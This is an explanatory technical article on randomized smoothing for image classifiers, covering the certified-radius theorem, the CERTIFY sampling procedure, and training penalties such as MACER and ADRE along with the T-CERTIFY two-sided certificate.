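# Training penalties on a classifier's noise-averaged output and the certified radius under Gaussian smoothing

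## How votes under Gaussian noise become a certified radius

Randomized smoothing gives a classifier a mathematical guarantee against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen by an attacker to make a network output the wrong label. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem gives a distance around the input within which no perturbation can change the winner. The guarantee depends on the network only through its votes under noise, so much research since 2019 has focused on training networks to vote more decisively. One common approach adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. The penalty is larger when the correct class has only a small lead under noise.

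The theorem in general use comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Its starting point is a base classifier f, the trained network that labels one noisy copy of an input x. The noise ε is Gaussian and independent in every coordinate, with standard deviation σ, the noise level. Under this noise the base classifier outputs its most frequent class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. These are the vote probabilities, and the smoothed classifier is the one that returns the class belonging to p_A. Cohen and colleagues proved that it returns the same class for every perturbed input x + δ as long as the length of δ stays below

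R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96. R is the certified radius, measured in the L2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixels. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a perturbation of length 1.0 can change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, a hundred pixels by 25 steps each, or a thousand by 8.

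In practice almost everyone uses a shorter, one-sided form. It treats all the other classes as a single opponent and replaces p_B with 1 − p_A. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) equals −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula collapses to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The short form loses little of the radius as long as most votes outside the top class go to one runner-up, which Cohen and colleagues found to be the typical case. It certifies nothing once p_A is 0.5 or less, but *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that a separate estimate of p_B can still yield a positive radius.

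### Why the formula holds

Cohen and colleagues proved the theorem with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a tool from hypothesis testing. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof that shows more clearly how noise affects a network. Let h be any score between 0 and 1, and let ĥ(x) be its average over noisy copies of x. If h is 1 when the base classifier votes for class A and 0 otherwise, then ĥ(x) is p_A. Even if h changes abruptly, ĥ cannot change quickly as x moves, and the proof finds the exact limit on how fast it can change.

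When σ = 1, moving x in a unit direction u changes ĥ at a rate equal to the average of h(x + ε) multiplied by ε·u, the component of the noise along u. For a fixed average score p, this rate is largest when h equals 1 on the side of a flat boundary perpendicular to u where ε·u is larger, and 0 on the other side, because any other h could increase the rate by shifting some weight further along u. The maximum rate is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the normal density. By the chain rule, the rate of change of Φ⁻¹(ĥ) is the rate of change of ĥ divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so it can never exceed 1. For a general noise level, measuring distance in units of σ gives a limit of 1/σ per unit of distance.

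A perturbation δ can lower Φ⁻¹ of class A's vote probability by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹ of any other class's vote probability by at most the same amount. The gap between them therefore shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖/σ, so class A keeps the most votes as long as ‖δ‖ is less than the radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the vote probabilities of A and the runner-up before the perturbation.

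R is the largest radius that can be certified from the two vote probabilities alone. For every perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same probabilities whose smoothed version changes its answer. The base classifier's boundary is again flat and perpendicular to the perturbation. Real networks have more complicated boundaries, so the true safe distance around an input may be much greater than R. In one of Cohen and colleagues' constructions, the smoothed classifier returns the same label everywhere, but the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. Within this framework, a larger certificate therefore requires more noise or more favorable vote probabilities.

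### The certification procedure

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, with a procedure called CERTIFY. It runs the base classifier on a small batch of noisy copies of the input, 100 in the standard setting, and takes the most frequent label as its guess at the top class. Then it draws a fresh batch of N = 100,000 copies, where N is the certification budget, and counts how many receive that label. The second batch has to be fresh because the most frequent class in a batch got there partly by luck, so its share of that batch tends to overstate its true probability.

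The procedure uses the count k to compute a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact confidence bound for the success rate in repeated yes-or-no trials. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives it as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and N − k + 1. If the bound is above 0.5, CERTIFY returns the class and a certified radius equal to σΦ⁻¹ of the bound. Otherwise it abstains. A wrong guess in the first batch rarely leads to a false certificate, because a class that is not the true winner has a vote probability of at most 0.5, so its bound exceeds 0.5 with probability at most α.

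The table gives example radii at σ = 0.5. The middle column is the radius from the formula, using the exact vote probability. The right-hand column is the radius CERTIFY returns when exactly that share of the 100,000 copies votes for the class.

| Vote probability p_A | Radius from the formula | Radius after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.641 | 0.632 |
| 0.99 | 1.163 | 1.145 |
| 0.999 | 1.545 | 1.500 |
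| 1 | unbounded | 1.906 |

Sampling reduces the radius only slightly in the first three rows. Small increases in p_A add much more to the radius when p_A is close to 1. Going from 90% to 99% of the votes adds about 0.52, and the next 0.9 percentage points add another 0.38.

The last row shows the largest radius that can be certified, which occurs when all N copies vote for the same class. A class with vote probability p wins every vote with probability p^N, so the lower bound on p is the value at which p^N equals α, namely α^(1/N). For N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8. No input can therefore receive a radius above roughly 3.8σ, even if the network outputs the same label for every image and so is robust at any distance. The limit is about 0.95 at σ = 0.25, 1.9 at σ = 0.5 and 3.8 at σ = 1.

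The limit on the certified radius grows very slowly with the number of noisy copies. It is about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies and about 3.2σ with 10,000, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million. Cohen and colleagues give a rough figure of 100,000 copies for 4σ, but their formula gives about 218,000.

The budget is also what makes the method expensive. On a single graphics card of 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a small CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for a full-size ImageNet image. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, work that out as more than 1,500 GPU-hours for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Several groups have tried to cut the bill:

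- Chen and colleagues choose the number of copies input by input. On ImageNet at σ = 1 this brought certification down from 962 minutes to 250, with a loss of at most 0.05 in radius.
- *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tightens the Clopper–Pearson bound and stops sampling as soon as the evidence suffices.
- Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote probabilities in one pass. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of sampling with a fixed budget, and the extra training paid for itself after about 100,000 queries.
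- Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a cheap test calibrated on sample data. At radius 0.14 on ImageNet it certified 56% of inputs with a single pass, plus 50 to choose the label, where ordinary smoothing certified 70% with 2,000.

The last two give weaker guarantees than CERTIFY because theirs hold on average over inputs, not for each input separately. Training penalties change how the copies vote but not how much computation certification takes, since the same number of copies still has to go through the network.

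### Two ways to score a smoothed classifier

The literature summarizes the test inputs' labels and radii in two ways. One is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 this is the smoothed classifier's accuracy, with abstentions counted as errors. Published figures are approximate because each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but the curves barely moved when Cohen and colleagues corrected for this. The size of the test set matters more. Cohen and colleagues certified all of CIFAR-10 but only 500 ImageNet images, as did Salman and colleagues. With 500 images, a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so small differences between methods on ImageNet mean little.

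On CIFAR-10, with a 110-layer residual network as the base classifier, Cohen and colleagues obtained the following certified accuracies:

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

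The zeros appear because the certified radius has a maximum. At σ = 0.25 that maximum is 0.95, so certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is zero even if every vote is correct. More noise raises the maximum but lowers certified accuracy at small radii.

Curves like these often cross, which makes it hard to call one model better than another. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, therefore also reported the average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over the test set with misclassified inputs counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. For the networks of Cohen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, *MACER* reports an ACR of 0.416 at σ = 0.25, 0.491 at σ = 0.5 and 0.458 at σ = 1. ACR became the usual measure for new training methods, although Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*,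 argue that the field should drop it.

### Gaussian training and what it leaves undone

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean images votes badly. In high dimensions the noisy copies of an image look almost nothing like the image itself, and such a network has never seen anything like them. Cohen and colleagues, following earlier work by Lecuyer and colleagues, therefore added Gaussian noise to the training images and otherwise trained as usual. This is Gaussian training. For each image x with label y it draws m noisy copies and minimises the average cross-entropy loss

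(1/m) · Σᵢ L(x + δᵢ, y),

where each δᵢ comes from the same Gaussian distribution with noise level σ, and the cross-entropy L is the negative logarithm of the score that the network gives the correct class.

Cohen and colleagues showed that minimising the loss approximately maximises the logarithm of the correct class's vote probability. The result is approximate because it replaces the all-or-nothing vote with the smooth softmax score and uses an inequality to replace the logarithm of an average with the average of logarithms.

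But the logarithm of p_A and the radius respond very differently to increases in p_A. Raising p_A from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the logarithm by 0.18 and, at σ = 0.5, adds 0.13 to the radius. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 improves the logarithm by only 0.009 but adds 0.38 to the radius. Once the classifier labels most noisy copies correctly, the loss can barely improve, even though the radius grows fastest as p_A approaches 1.

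Sun and colleagues measured the effect in trained networks at σ = 0.5. They compared the average size of the training gradient on easy inputs, whose correct class has a vote probability above 0.5, and hard inputs, for which it is below 0.5. Under Gaussian training, the average was 10.1 on easy inputs, less than half the 22.7 on hard ones. This emphasis on hard inputs is sensible for learning labels, but it does little to widen the correct class's existing lead on easy inputs, which are the only ones with a certified radius.

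Cohen and colleagues suggested training directly for certified accuracy at a chosen radius. Salman and colleagues soon improved certified accuracy by changing only the training, keeping the architecture and certification procedure the same. They trained on adversarial examples aimed at the smoothed classifier, with noise added. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. These are the best results from a large grid of settings, chosen separately for each radius, so they overstate the method's benefit somewhat, but hardly enough to explain gains of about 15 points.

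Gaussian training adds noise to the training images and leaves the loss unchanged. Penalty methods also train on noisy images, but they add a term to the loss, multiplied by a weight λ that sets how much the term counts relative to predicting the correct label. Zhai and colleagues describe Gaussian training as a special case of their method, with one noisy copy per image and λ equal to zero.

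## Replacing vote counts with averaged softmax scores

At a fixed noise level the certified radius depends only on the vote probabilities, so a penalty meant to widen the correct class's lead would ideally act on p_A itself. Training by gradient descent makes that difficult. At every step the optimiser needs to know how a tiny change in each network weight would change the loss, and the estimate of p_A from k noisy copies of an image is a count:

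(1/k) · Σⱼ 1{f(x + εⱼ) = y}.

The indicator 1{·} equals 1 if the base classifier gives copy j the correct label y, and 0 otherwise. A tiny change in the weights almost never flips a label, so the count doesn't change and its gradient is zero. Zhai and colleagues point out that the exact p_A does change smoothly with the weights. It changes because a very small share of all possible noise draws lies right at the decision boundary, and a sample of 16 copies almost never contains one of them.

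Salman and colleagues tested a way around the problem when they searched for adversarial examples against smoothed classifiers. They used Stein's lemma, which expresses the gradient of a Gaussian average as the average of F(x + δ) · δ/σ², where F is the score or vote and δ is the noise. The formula contains no derivative of F, so it works for votes too. The resulting attack was weak, and they suspect that the estimate varies too much from sample to sample. The image's dimension supports this explanation, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, which makes δ/σ² about 55/σ long, while the gradient being estimated can never be longer than 0.4/σ. The lemma also gives the gradient with respect to the image, whereas a training penalty needs the gradient with respect to the weights.

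### Averaged scores and their own radius

The usual solution is to replace each vote with a softmax score. Let u_c(x) be the network's logit for class c, meaning its raw output before normalisation. The score is

z_c(x) = exp(β·u_c(x)) / Σ exp(β·u_c′(x)),

where the sum runs over all classes c′ and β is the inverse temperature, which is 1 in an ordinary network. Averaging over k noisy copies gives an estimate of the noise-averaged output:

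ẑ_c(x) = (1/k) · Σⱼ z_c(x + εⱼ).

Every score moves a little whenever the weights move, so ẑ has a useful gradient.

Averaged scores also come with a guarantee. Consider a classifier that returns the class with the highest exact average score, written E[z_c]. Zhai and colleagues proved that, if this classifier labels x correctly, no perturbation shorter than

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(E[z_y]) − Φ⁻¹(max E[z_y′]))

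can change its answer, where the maximum runs over the wrong classes. The proof is the Lipschitz argument behind the vote-based radius, which holds for any score between 0 and 1. The guarantee covers only the classifier that averages scores. It does not cover the smoothed classifier, which counts votes.

Both Zhai and colleagues and Salman and colleagues train with averaged scores but certify with votes, because votes allow tighter confidence bounds. A vote is a yes-or-no trial, so the exact Clopper–Pearson bound applies. A score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it requires a more general bound, such as Hoeffding's inequality or the empirical Bernstein bound, which takes the observed variance into account. If all 100,000 noisy copies give the correct class a score of 1, then at α = 0.001 Hoeffding's inequality certifies a radius of about 2.5σ, the Bernstein bound 3.6σ, and votes 3.8σ.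 When Zhai and colleagues certified nine CIFAR-10 models both ways, votes consistently gave the larger radius.

Choosing the conversion separately for each input can reverse that result. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, describe the choice as a tradeoff between margin and variance. Votes give the top class the largest lead, but when a score hovers around 0.5, small changes can flip the vote between 0 and 1. Softmax scores vary less but shrink the lead. Their procedure tries votes, softmax and sparsemax at 50 temperatures on a small sample, keeps the best and certifies with fresh noise. On CIFAR-10, it raised the best certified accuracy from 58.3% to 60.2% at radius 0.5 and from 29.9% to 32.4% at radius 1.0, without retraining.

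### Where scores and votes part

Two invented inputs from a two-class problem, with scores taken at β = 1, show how much the measures can differ.

- The steady input gives the correct class a score of 0.6 on every noisy copy.
- The split input gives the correct class 0.45 on 60% of copies and 0.99 on the other 40%.

On the steady input, the correct class wins every vote, so p_A is 1 and only the number of noisy copies limits the certified radius, which is about 3.8σ for 100,000 copies. The average score is 0.6, which gives a radius of only 0.25σ. On the split input, the average score is 0.6 · 0.45 + 0.4 · 0.99 = 0.666, which gives a radius of 0.43σ for the correct class. But the correct class wins only 40% of the votes, so vote counting returns the wrong label.

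Raising β brings the two measures together, since it stretches the gap between the logits and pushes every score towards 0 or 1.

| Average score of the correct class | Steady input | Split input |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.600 | 0.666 |
| β = 4 | 0.835 | 0.586 |
| β = 16 | 0.998 | 0.423 |
| Share of votes | 1 | 0.4 |

The class with the highest averaged softmax score for the split input changes at a β of about 8. This matters for a penalty that acts only on correctly classified inputs, as that of Zhai and colleagues does. At β = 1, the penalty would widen the correct class's lead in softmax score on the split input, even though that class does not lead in votes. It would also act strongly on the steady input, where it is unnecessary.

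The mismatch can also be seen as a fault of votes. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, object that a vote cast with 51% confidence counts as much as one cast with 99%. With networks from Cohen and colleagues at σ = 0.25, they found that certified radii had very little correlation with softmax scores, and many ImageNet images had a low score but a large radius. They also explain why a steady score gets such a small radius. The theorem uses only the average score, so its radius must hold even in the worst case, where the score jumps from 0 to 1 at a flat boundary. If the score is known to be 0.55 on every noisy copy, this worst case is impossible and no perturbation can lower the average. Kumar and colleagues therefore use the whole distribution of scores to certify the average, which gives much larger radii than using the average alone.

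### The cost of a high inverse temperature

A very large β brings back the difficulty that the scores were meant to solve. The gradient of a two-class score s with respect to the logit gap is β·s·(1 − s). At β = 16 it is 4 for a copy exactly on the decision boundary, but only 0.02 for a copy of the steady input, a tenth of its value at β = 1. The few copies near the boundary supply nearly all of the gradient, and these copies change at every step. Salman and colleagues expected a larger β to make the averaged score a better approximation of the vote but the optimisation increasingly ill-behaved.

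Zhai and colleagues kept training stable by using a large β in the penalty but not in the classification loss. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the ACR rose from 0.513 at β = 1 to 0.556 at β = 16, then fell to 0.517 at β = 64. At σ = 0.5, the gain was smaller, from 0.696 to 0.712, and at β = 64 the ACR fell to 0.579 and accuracy at radius 0 dropped from 60% to 45%. The ACR varied without a clear pattern between β = 2 and β = 32, so the exact value seems to matter little in that range.

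### The loss of the average and the average of the losses

Gaussian training computes the cross-entropy loss on each of several noisy copies of an input and averages the losses. The alternative is to average the softmax scores over the copies first and take a single logarithm, −log ẑ_y(x). The negative logarithm is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the loss of the averaged scores is never larger than the average of the losses.

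If two noisy copies give the correct class scores of 0.99 and 0.01, the loss of the average score is 0.69, while the average of the two losses is 2.31. Raising the lower score from 0.01 to 0.02 reduces the average of the losses by 0.35 but the loss of the average by only 0.01. Training on the average of the losses therefore focuses on the copies with the lowest scores. The loss of the average depends only on the sum of the scores, which is what a classifier that averages scores uses.

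Salman and colleagues found the distinction crucial for attacks. Cohen and colleagues had searched for perturbations that maximise the average of the losses, which did not work well. Maximising the loss of the average worked well because it lowers the score on which the smoothed prediction depends. The evidence for training is less clear. Zhai and colleagues trained on the loss of the average with no penalty and 16 copies per image, and reached an ACR of 0.488 at σ = 0.25, against 0.416 for Gaussian training. But they trained their networks for 440 epochs and the baseline was trained for 150, so longer training may explain some of the gain.

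### What a small number of copies does

Training replaces the exact average E[z_y] with ẑ_y, which is called a plug-in estimate. The estimate ẑ_y is itself unbiased, but −log ẑ_y and Φ⁻¹(ẑ_y) are not, because both functions are curved. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k. For the split input at β = 1, the expected values are:

| Noisy copies k | Loss of the average | Radius from averaged scores |
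|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 0.86σ |
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.61σ |
| 16 | 0.411 | 0.44σ |
| Exact average | 0.406 | 0.43σ |

The estimated loss is too high when scores vary between noisy copies, so minimizing it pushes the network towards scores that agree. The estimated radius is too large because Φ⁻¹ curves upwards above 0.5. A penalty that rewards a large estimated radius can therefore favour a network that scores near 1 on a few copies and low on the others.

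With k = 1, the loss of the average equals the average of the losses, and the "radius" is just a transformed score of one noisy copy. Zhai and colleagues measured a much lower ACR in this case. With a penalty weight of 12 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the ACR was 0.306 for one copy, 0.589 for two, 0.665 for four and 0.712 for sixteen. One copy did worse than Gaussian training without any penalty, which reached 0.491. The drop was smaller at σ = 0.25, where the ACR was 0.448 for one copy and 0.556 for sixteen.

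Training takes longer with more noisy copies, since each one needs its own forward and backward pass. On CIFAR-10, an epoch with 16 copies took Zhai and colleagues 504 seconds, compared with 31 seconds for Gaussian training. On ImageNet they used only two copies.

### Averaging without sampling

Two groups tried to remove the noisy copies from training. Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh (2021), in *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances*, send a description of the noise through the network instead of samples. They assume that the noisy activations in every layer follow a Gaussian distribution, which a mean and a covariance matrix describe completely. The input starts with mean x and covariance σ²I, and each layer updates both:

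1. A convolution applies its weights W to the mean and turns the covariance Σ into WᵀΣW. Tracking correlations between all pairs of pixels would be too expensive, so the method keeps one covariance matrix per layer and inflates it by a factor 1 + r_max, where r_max is an assumed limit on the correlation.
2. A ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, has a known formula for the mean of its output. The covariance stays as it was, which serves as an upper bound.
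3. The last layer yields logits with means μ and covariance Σ. Class A beats the runner-up B whenever its logit is larger, which happens with probability Φ of (μ_A − μ_B) / √(Σ_AA + Σ_BB − 2Σ_AB).

The radius is σ times that ratio, because Φ⁻¹ cancels Φ. It has a gradient everywhere and needs no softmax scores. The method approximates the vote directly, which removes the mismatch between scores and votes but requires the Gaussian assumption.

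Training ran about five times faster than with the sampling method of Zhai and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 times faster on ImageNet. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5 the ACR was 0.560, against 0.553 with sampling. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.518 against 0.556 at σ = 0.25, and 0.543 against 0.726 at σ = 0.5. Zhen and colleagues call the compromise marginal, but the CIFAR-10 gap at σ = 0.5 is large. Part of that gap may come from the architecture, since they used an 18-layer network and the sampling figures match those of a 110-layer one. The approximation also loosens with depth. In an ImageNet network, the tracked bound was 5% above an estimate from 1,000 samples in the first layer and 70% above in the seventeenth. Certification still needed the usual noisy copies, so only training was faster.

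Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Adversarial Boot Camp*, instead train a network v to output the Gaussian average of an existing network f in one pass. Their loss uses no labels:

½‖softmax(v(x)) − softmax(f(x))‖² + (σ²/2)‖∇v(x)‖².

The first term keeps v close to f, and the second penalises outputs that change quickly with the input. Bishop showed in 1995 that training on noisy inputs with a squared-error loss is approximately equivalent to training on clean inputs with such a gradient penalty. Campbell and colleagues use this equivalence in reverse. Their derivation starts from the heat equation. If f is the initial temperature, the Gaussian average of f is the temperature after a fixed time. Taking one discrete time step of the equation is equivalent to minimising the sum of a distance term and a gradient term.

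The match is loose in several places. The derivation treats the data as uniformly distributed, and the softmax in the distance term is a practical addition to keep that term small. Solving the minimisation problem for a single full time step gives the gradient term a weight of σ²/4, but the loss uses σ²/2, which corresponds to noise about 1.4 times as strong.

On ImageNet, Campbell and colleagues retrained an ordinary network for one epoch at σ = 0.25, adding noise to half the images. The new network, v, had a top-5 accuracy of 86.1% on clean images, against 85.3% for a network from Cohen and colleagues, and the certified accuracy curves were comparable. The claim that v is certifiably robust with a single query goes too far, because the theorem covers an exact Gaussian average and v only approximates one. To obtain radii, Campbell and colleagues ran CERTIFY on v and skipped only the first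 batch of noisy copies, which is used to guess the top class. Those radii apply to the smoothed version of v, so v's single-pass prediction has no certificate.

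## Penalising the strongest wrong class

The certified radius grows when the correct class gains probability under noise and when its closest rival loses some. Gaussian training acts on the correct class. In *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020) added a penalty that acts on the rival, called ADRE for "adaptive radius enhancing".

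For an input x with label y, the loss is built up as follows:

1. Draw k noisy copies of x and compute the softmax scores of each.
2. Average the cross-entropy over the copies, as in Gaussian training.
3. Average the scores of the same copies to get the noise-averaged output ẑ(x), and find the wrong class with the highest average. Call it b.
4. Subtract λ times the cross-entropy of ẑ(x) against b.

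Since the cross-entropy against b is −log ẑ_b(x), the result is

(1/k) · Σⱼ −log z_y(x + εⱼ) + λ · log ẑ_b(x).

This loss falls when the network gives the correct class a high score on each copy and gives b a low probability on average. Feng and colleagues found that using the same copies for both terms halved the number of forward passes without reducing accuracy or robustness.

### Correct and misclassified inputs

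When the averaged scores favour the right label, class b is the runner-up, and lowering its score enlarges the radius. Otherwise, b is the predicted class. A misclassified input also has a radius, within which the prediction stays wrong, so lowering b's score shrinks that radius and may correct the label. The same formula covers both cases without a check for which one applies.

The strength of the push differs greatly between the terms. For one noisy copy, three classes and λ = 0.1, the table gives the sum of the rates at which each term raises the correct class's logit and lowers b's logit.

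| Scores (correct, b, other) | Push from cross-entropy | Push from the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.999, 0.0008, 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.20 |

The penalty has little effect on the misclassified copy. On the very confident copy, it is about a hundred times as strong as the cross-entropy, whose gradient is close to zero there. So although Feng and colleagues present ADRE as a balance between accuracy and robustness, it acts mostly on copies that the network already labels correctly, where Gaussian training has little effect.

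With several noisy copies, the penalty pushes on each in proportion to its contribution to b's average score. If two copies give b scores of 0.01 and 0.39, the second receives 97.5% of the push. Averaging the scores before taking the logarithm therefore concentrates the penalty on the copies most likely to become votes for b.

### The link to large-margin training

Large-margin training tries to widen the gap between the correct class and its strongest competitor, not just to get the label right. Feng and colleagues connect ADRE to it through an inequality. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is never below √(2π), about 2.5, so

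R ≥ 1.25σ · (p_A − p_B),

and a wider gap in vote probabilities guarantees a larger radius. The inequality is loose where the radius is large. For p_A = 0.999 and p_B = 0.001 it guarantees 1.25σ, while the true radius is 3.09σ.

For a single noisy copy the link is exact, because the ratio of two softmax scores depends only on the difference between their logits. The ADRE loss can then be rearranged into

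(1 − λ) · (−log z_y) − λ · (u_y − u_b),

which is slightly weakened cross-entropy plus a reward proportional to the logit gap. This is a large-margin loss for the base classifier on noisy images. Only with several copies does the penalty depend on anything averaged over noise.

### A reward without a floor

Unlike cross-entropy, which can't go below zero, the ADRE loss has no lower bound. On a correctly classified input, log ẑ_b tends to minus infinity as the runner-up's averaged score goes to zero, while the cross-entropy term settles near zero.

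Reducing the averaged score of the strongest wrong class, b, still lowers the loss after the certified radius has stopped growing. At λ = 0.1, cutting that score from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ lowers the loss by 0.23, as much as cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01. With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, and a class reaches that limit once its rivals hold less than roughly 0.00007 of the vote.

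A network can even gain the reward without changing any votes, by multiplying all its logits by a growing factor. Every copy keeps its label, so the vote probabilities and the radius stay the same. With k = 1, the loss falls by λ times the logit gap on correctly labelled copies and rises by the full gap on wrongly labelled ones. If the gaps are about equally large on both kinds of copy, scaling up lowers the total loss once more than 1/(1 + λ) of the copies are correctly labelled, which is 91% at λ = 0.1 and 77% at λ = 0.3.

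Two things limit the damage. If the classifier gives nearly all of the score for one of the k copies to a wrong class, ẑ_b is at least about 1/k, so the penalty can't fall much below −λ log k, which is −0.21 at k = 8 and λ = 0.1. The penalty can fall without limit only on inputs where every copy is classified correctly. The ImageNet experiments used a single copy, but Feng and colleagues trained with label smoothing of 0.1, which also limits the damage, perhaps by accident. It spreads a tenth of the target probability evenly over all classes, so driving any wrong class's score to zero raises the loss. At λ = 0.05 this increase outweighs the penalty, and the loss is again bounded below. At λ = 0.1 the two almost cancel.

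Zhai and colleagues chose a more deliberate remedy in the same year. Their reward stops at a fixed radius and applies only to correctly classified inputs, according to the formula in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020).

### Rewarding the radius without the label

Feng and colleagues also tried what looks like the more natural objective: keep the cross-entropy and subtract the radius itself, computed from the two highest averaged scores,

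λ′ · (Φ⁻¹(ẑ_top) − Φ⁻¹(ẑ_second)).

Training was unstable and could settle in bad local minima, especially when λ′ was large. The paper's explanation is that the radius term ignores the correct label, so it rewards a confidently wrong classifier as much as a confidently right one.

The problem appears even with two classes and one noisy copy of the input. Let s be the score of the correct class. When s is below 0.5, the cross-entropy term raises it and the radius term lowers it. Near 0.5 the radius term is stronger if λ′ exceeds about 0.4, so a score that starts just below 0.5 decreases until the two terms balance. At λ′ = 1 they balance at s ≈ 0.06, where the network gives the wrong class 94% and any small change in s increases the loss. The ADRE loss has no such local minimum, because in the same setting it is −log s + λ log(1 − s), which always falls as s rises.

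Feng and colleagues suspected that a more careful initialisation might rescue the label-free version, but they did not pursue it.

### Where the lost probability goes

The penalty takes probability away from the strongest wrong class, b, without specifying which class should receive it. For example, training might change an input's averaged outputs from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), with the correct class first, to (0.70, 0.15, 0.15). This example treats the averages as vote probabilities.

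| Outputs | Two-sided radius | One-sided radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.68σ | 0.52σ |
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.78σ | 0.52σ |
| 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.86σ | 0.67σ |

The two-sided radius rises by 0.10σ between the first two rows. The one-sided radius, which CERTIFY returns, stays the same because it depends only on p_A, so standard certification would not show the improvement. In the last row, the probability taken from b goes to the correct class instead, and both radii grow.

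How often the second row occurs has to be measured, but the softmax function gives some guidance. Lowering only b's logit shares the freed probability among the other classes in proportion to their current scores. Starting from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), seven eighths goes to the correct class, so the one-sided radius should reflect much of ADRE's effect on inputs with a clear winner. Even splits like the one in the second row are also untypical, because a single runner-up often takes most of the remaining votes.

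### T-CERTIFY

To capture the rest, Feng and colleagues designed a certification procedure that bounds p_A and p_B separately. T-CERTIFY samples noisy copies as CERTIFY does but spends the permitted error probability α = 0.001 differently:

1. Reserve a part α′ for p_A and compute its Clopper–Pearson lower bound at that level.
2. Spend the remaining α − α′ on an upper bound for p_B. For a candidate value p, calculate for each class other than the top one the probability that a class with vote probability p would receive as few votes as that class did. The bound is the smallest p at which these probabilities sum to no more than α − α′. The sum runs over all the classes because nobody knows in advance which one is the true runner-up.
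3. Insert both bounds into the two-sided formula.
4. Repeat for ten values of α′, from 0.1α to α, and return the largest radius. At α′ = α nothing remains for p_B, and the procedure falls back on CERTIFY's radius.

If the 100,000 votes fall exactly as in the example, an even split of α gives a certified radius of about 0.67σ for (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and 0.77σ for (0.70, 0.15, 0.15), while CERTIFY returns 0.51σ for both.

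The proof that the error stays below α has a small gap, because it fixes α′ beforehand, whereas the algorithm picks the most favourable α′ after seeing the votes. A bound that fails at a strict level also fails at every looser one, so the probability that the p_A bound fails for at least one α′ is at most α, and for the p_B bound it is at most 0.9α. The error rate is therefore at most 1.9α, or 0.19% rather than the stated 0.1%. Running the procedure with α roughly halved would bring this limit back to about 0.1% and reduce the radius only slightly.

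Feng and colleagues compared the two procedures on representative networks for both datasets. T-CERTIFY gave higher certified accuracy at every radius, and its advantage grew with the noise level. This pattern follows from the formula. If the votes outside the top class split evenly between two rivals, the two-sided radius is longer by 0.26σ at p_A = 0.7 but by only 0.10σ at p_A = 0.999. More noise lowers p_A, which increases the gain. But T-CERTIFY doesn't raise the 3.8σ limit, and it still abstains when the lower bound on p_A is 0.5 or less. For example, an input with votes of (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) gets no certificate, although its true two-sided radius is 0.20σ.

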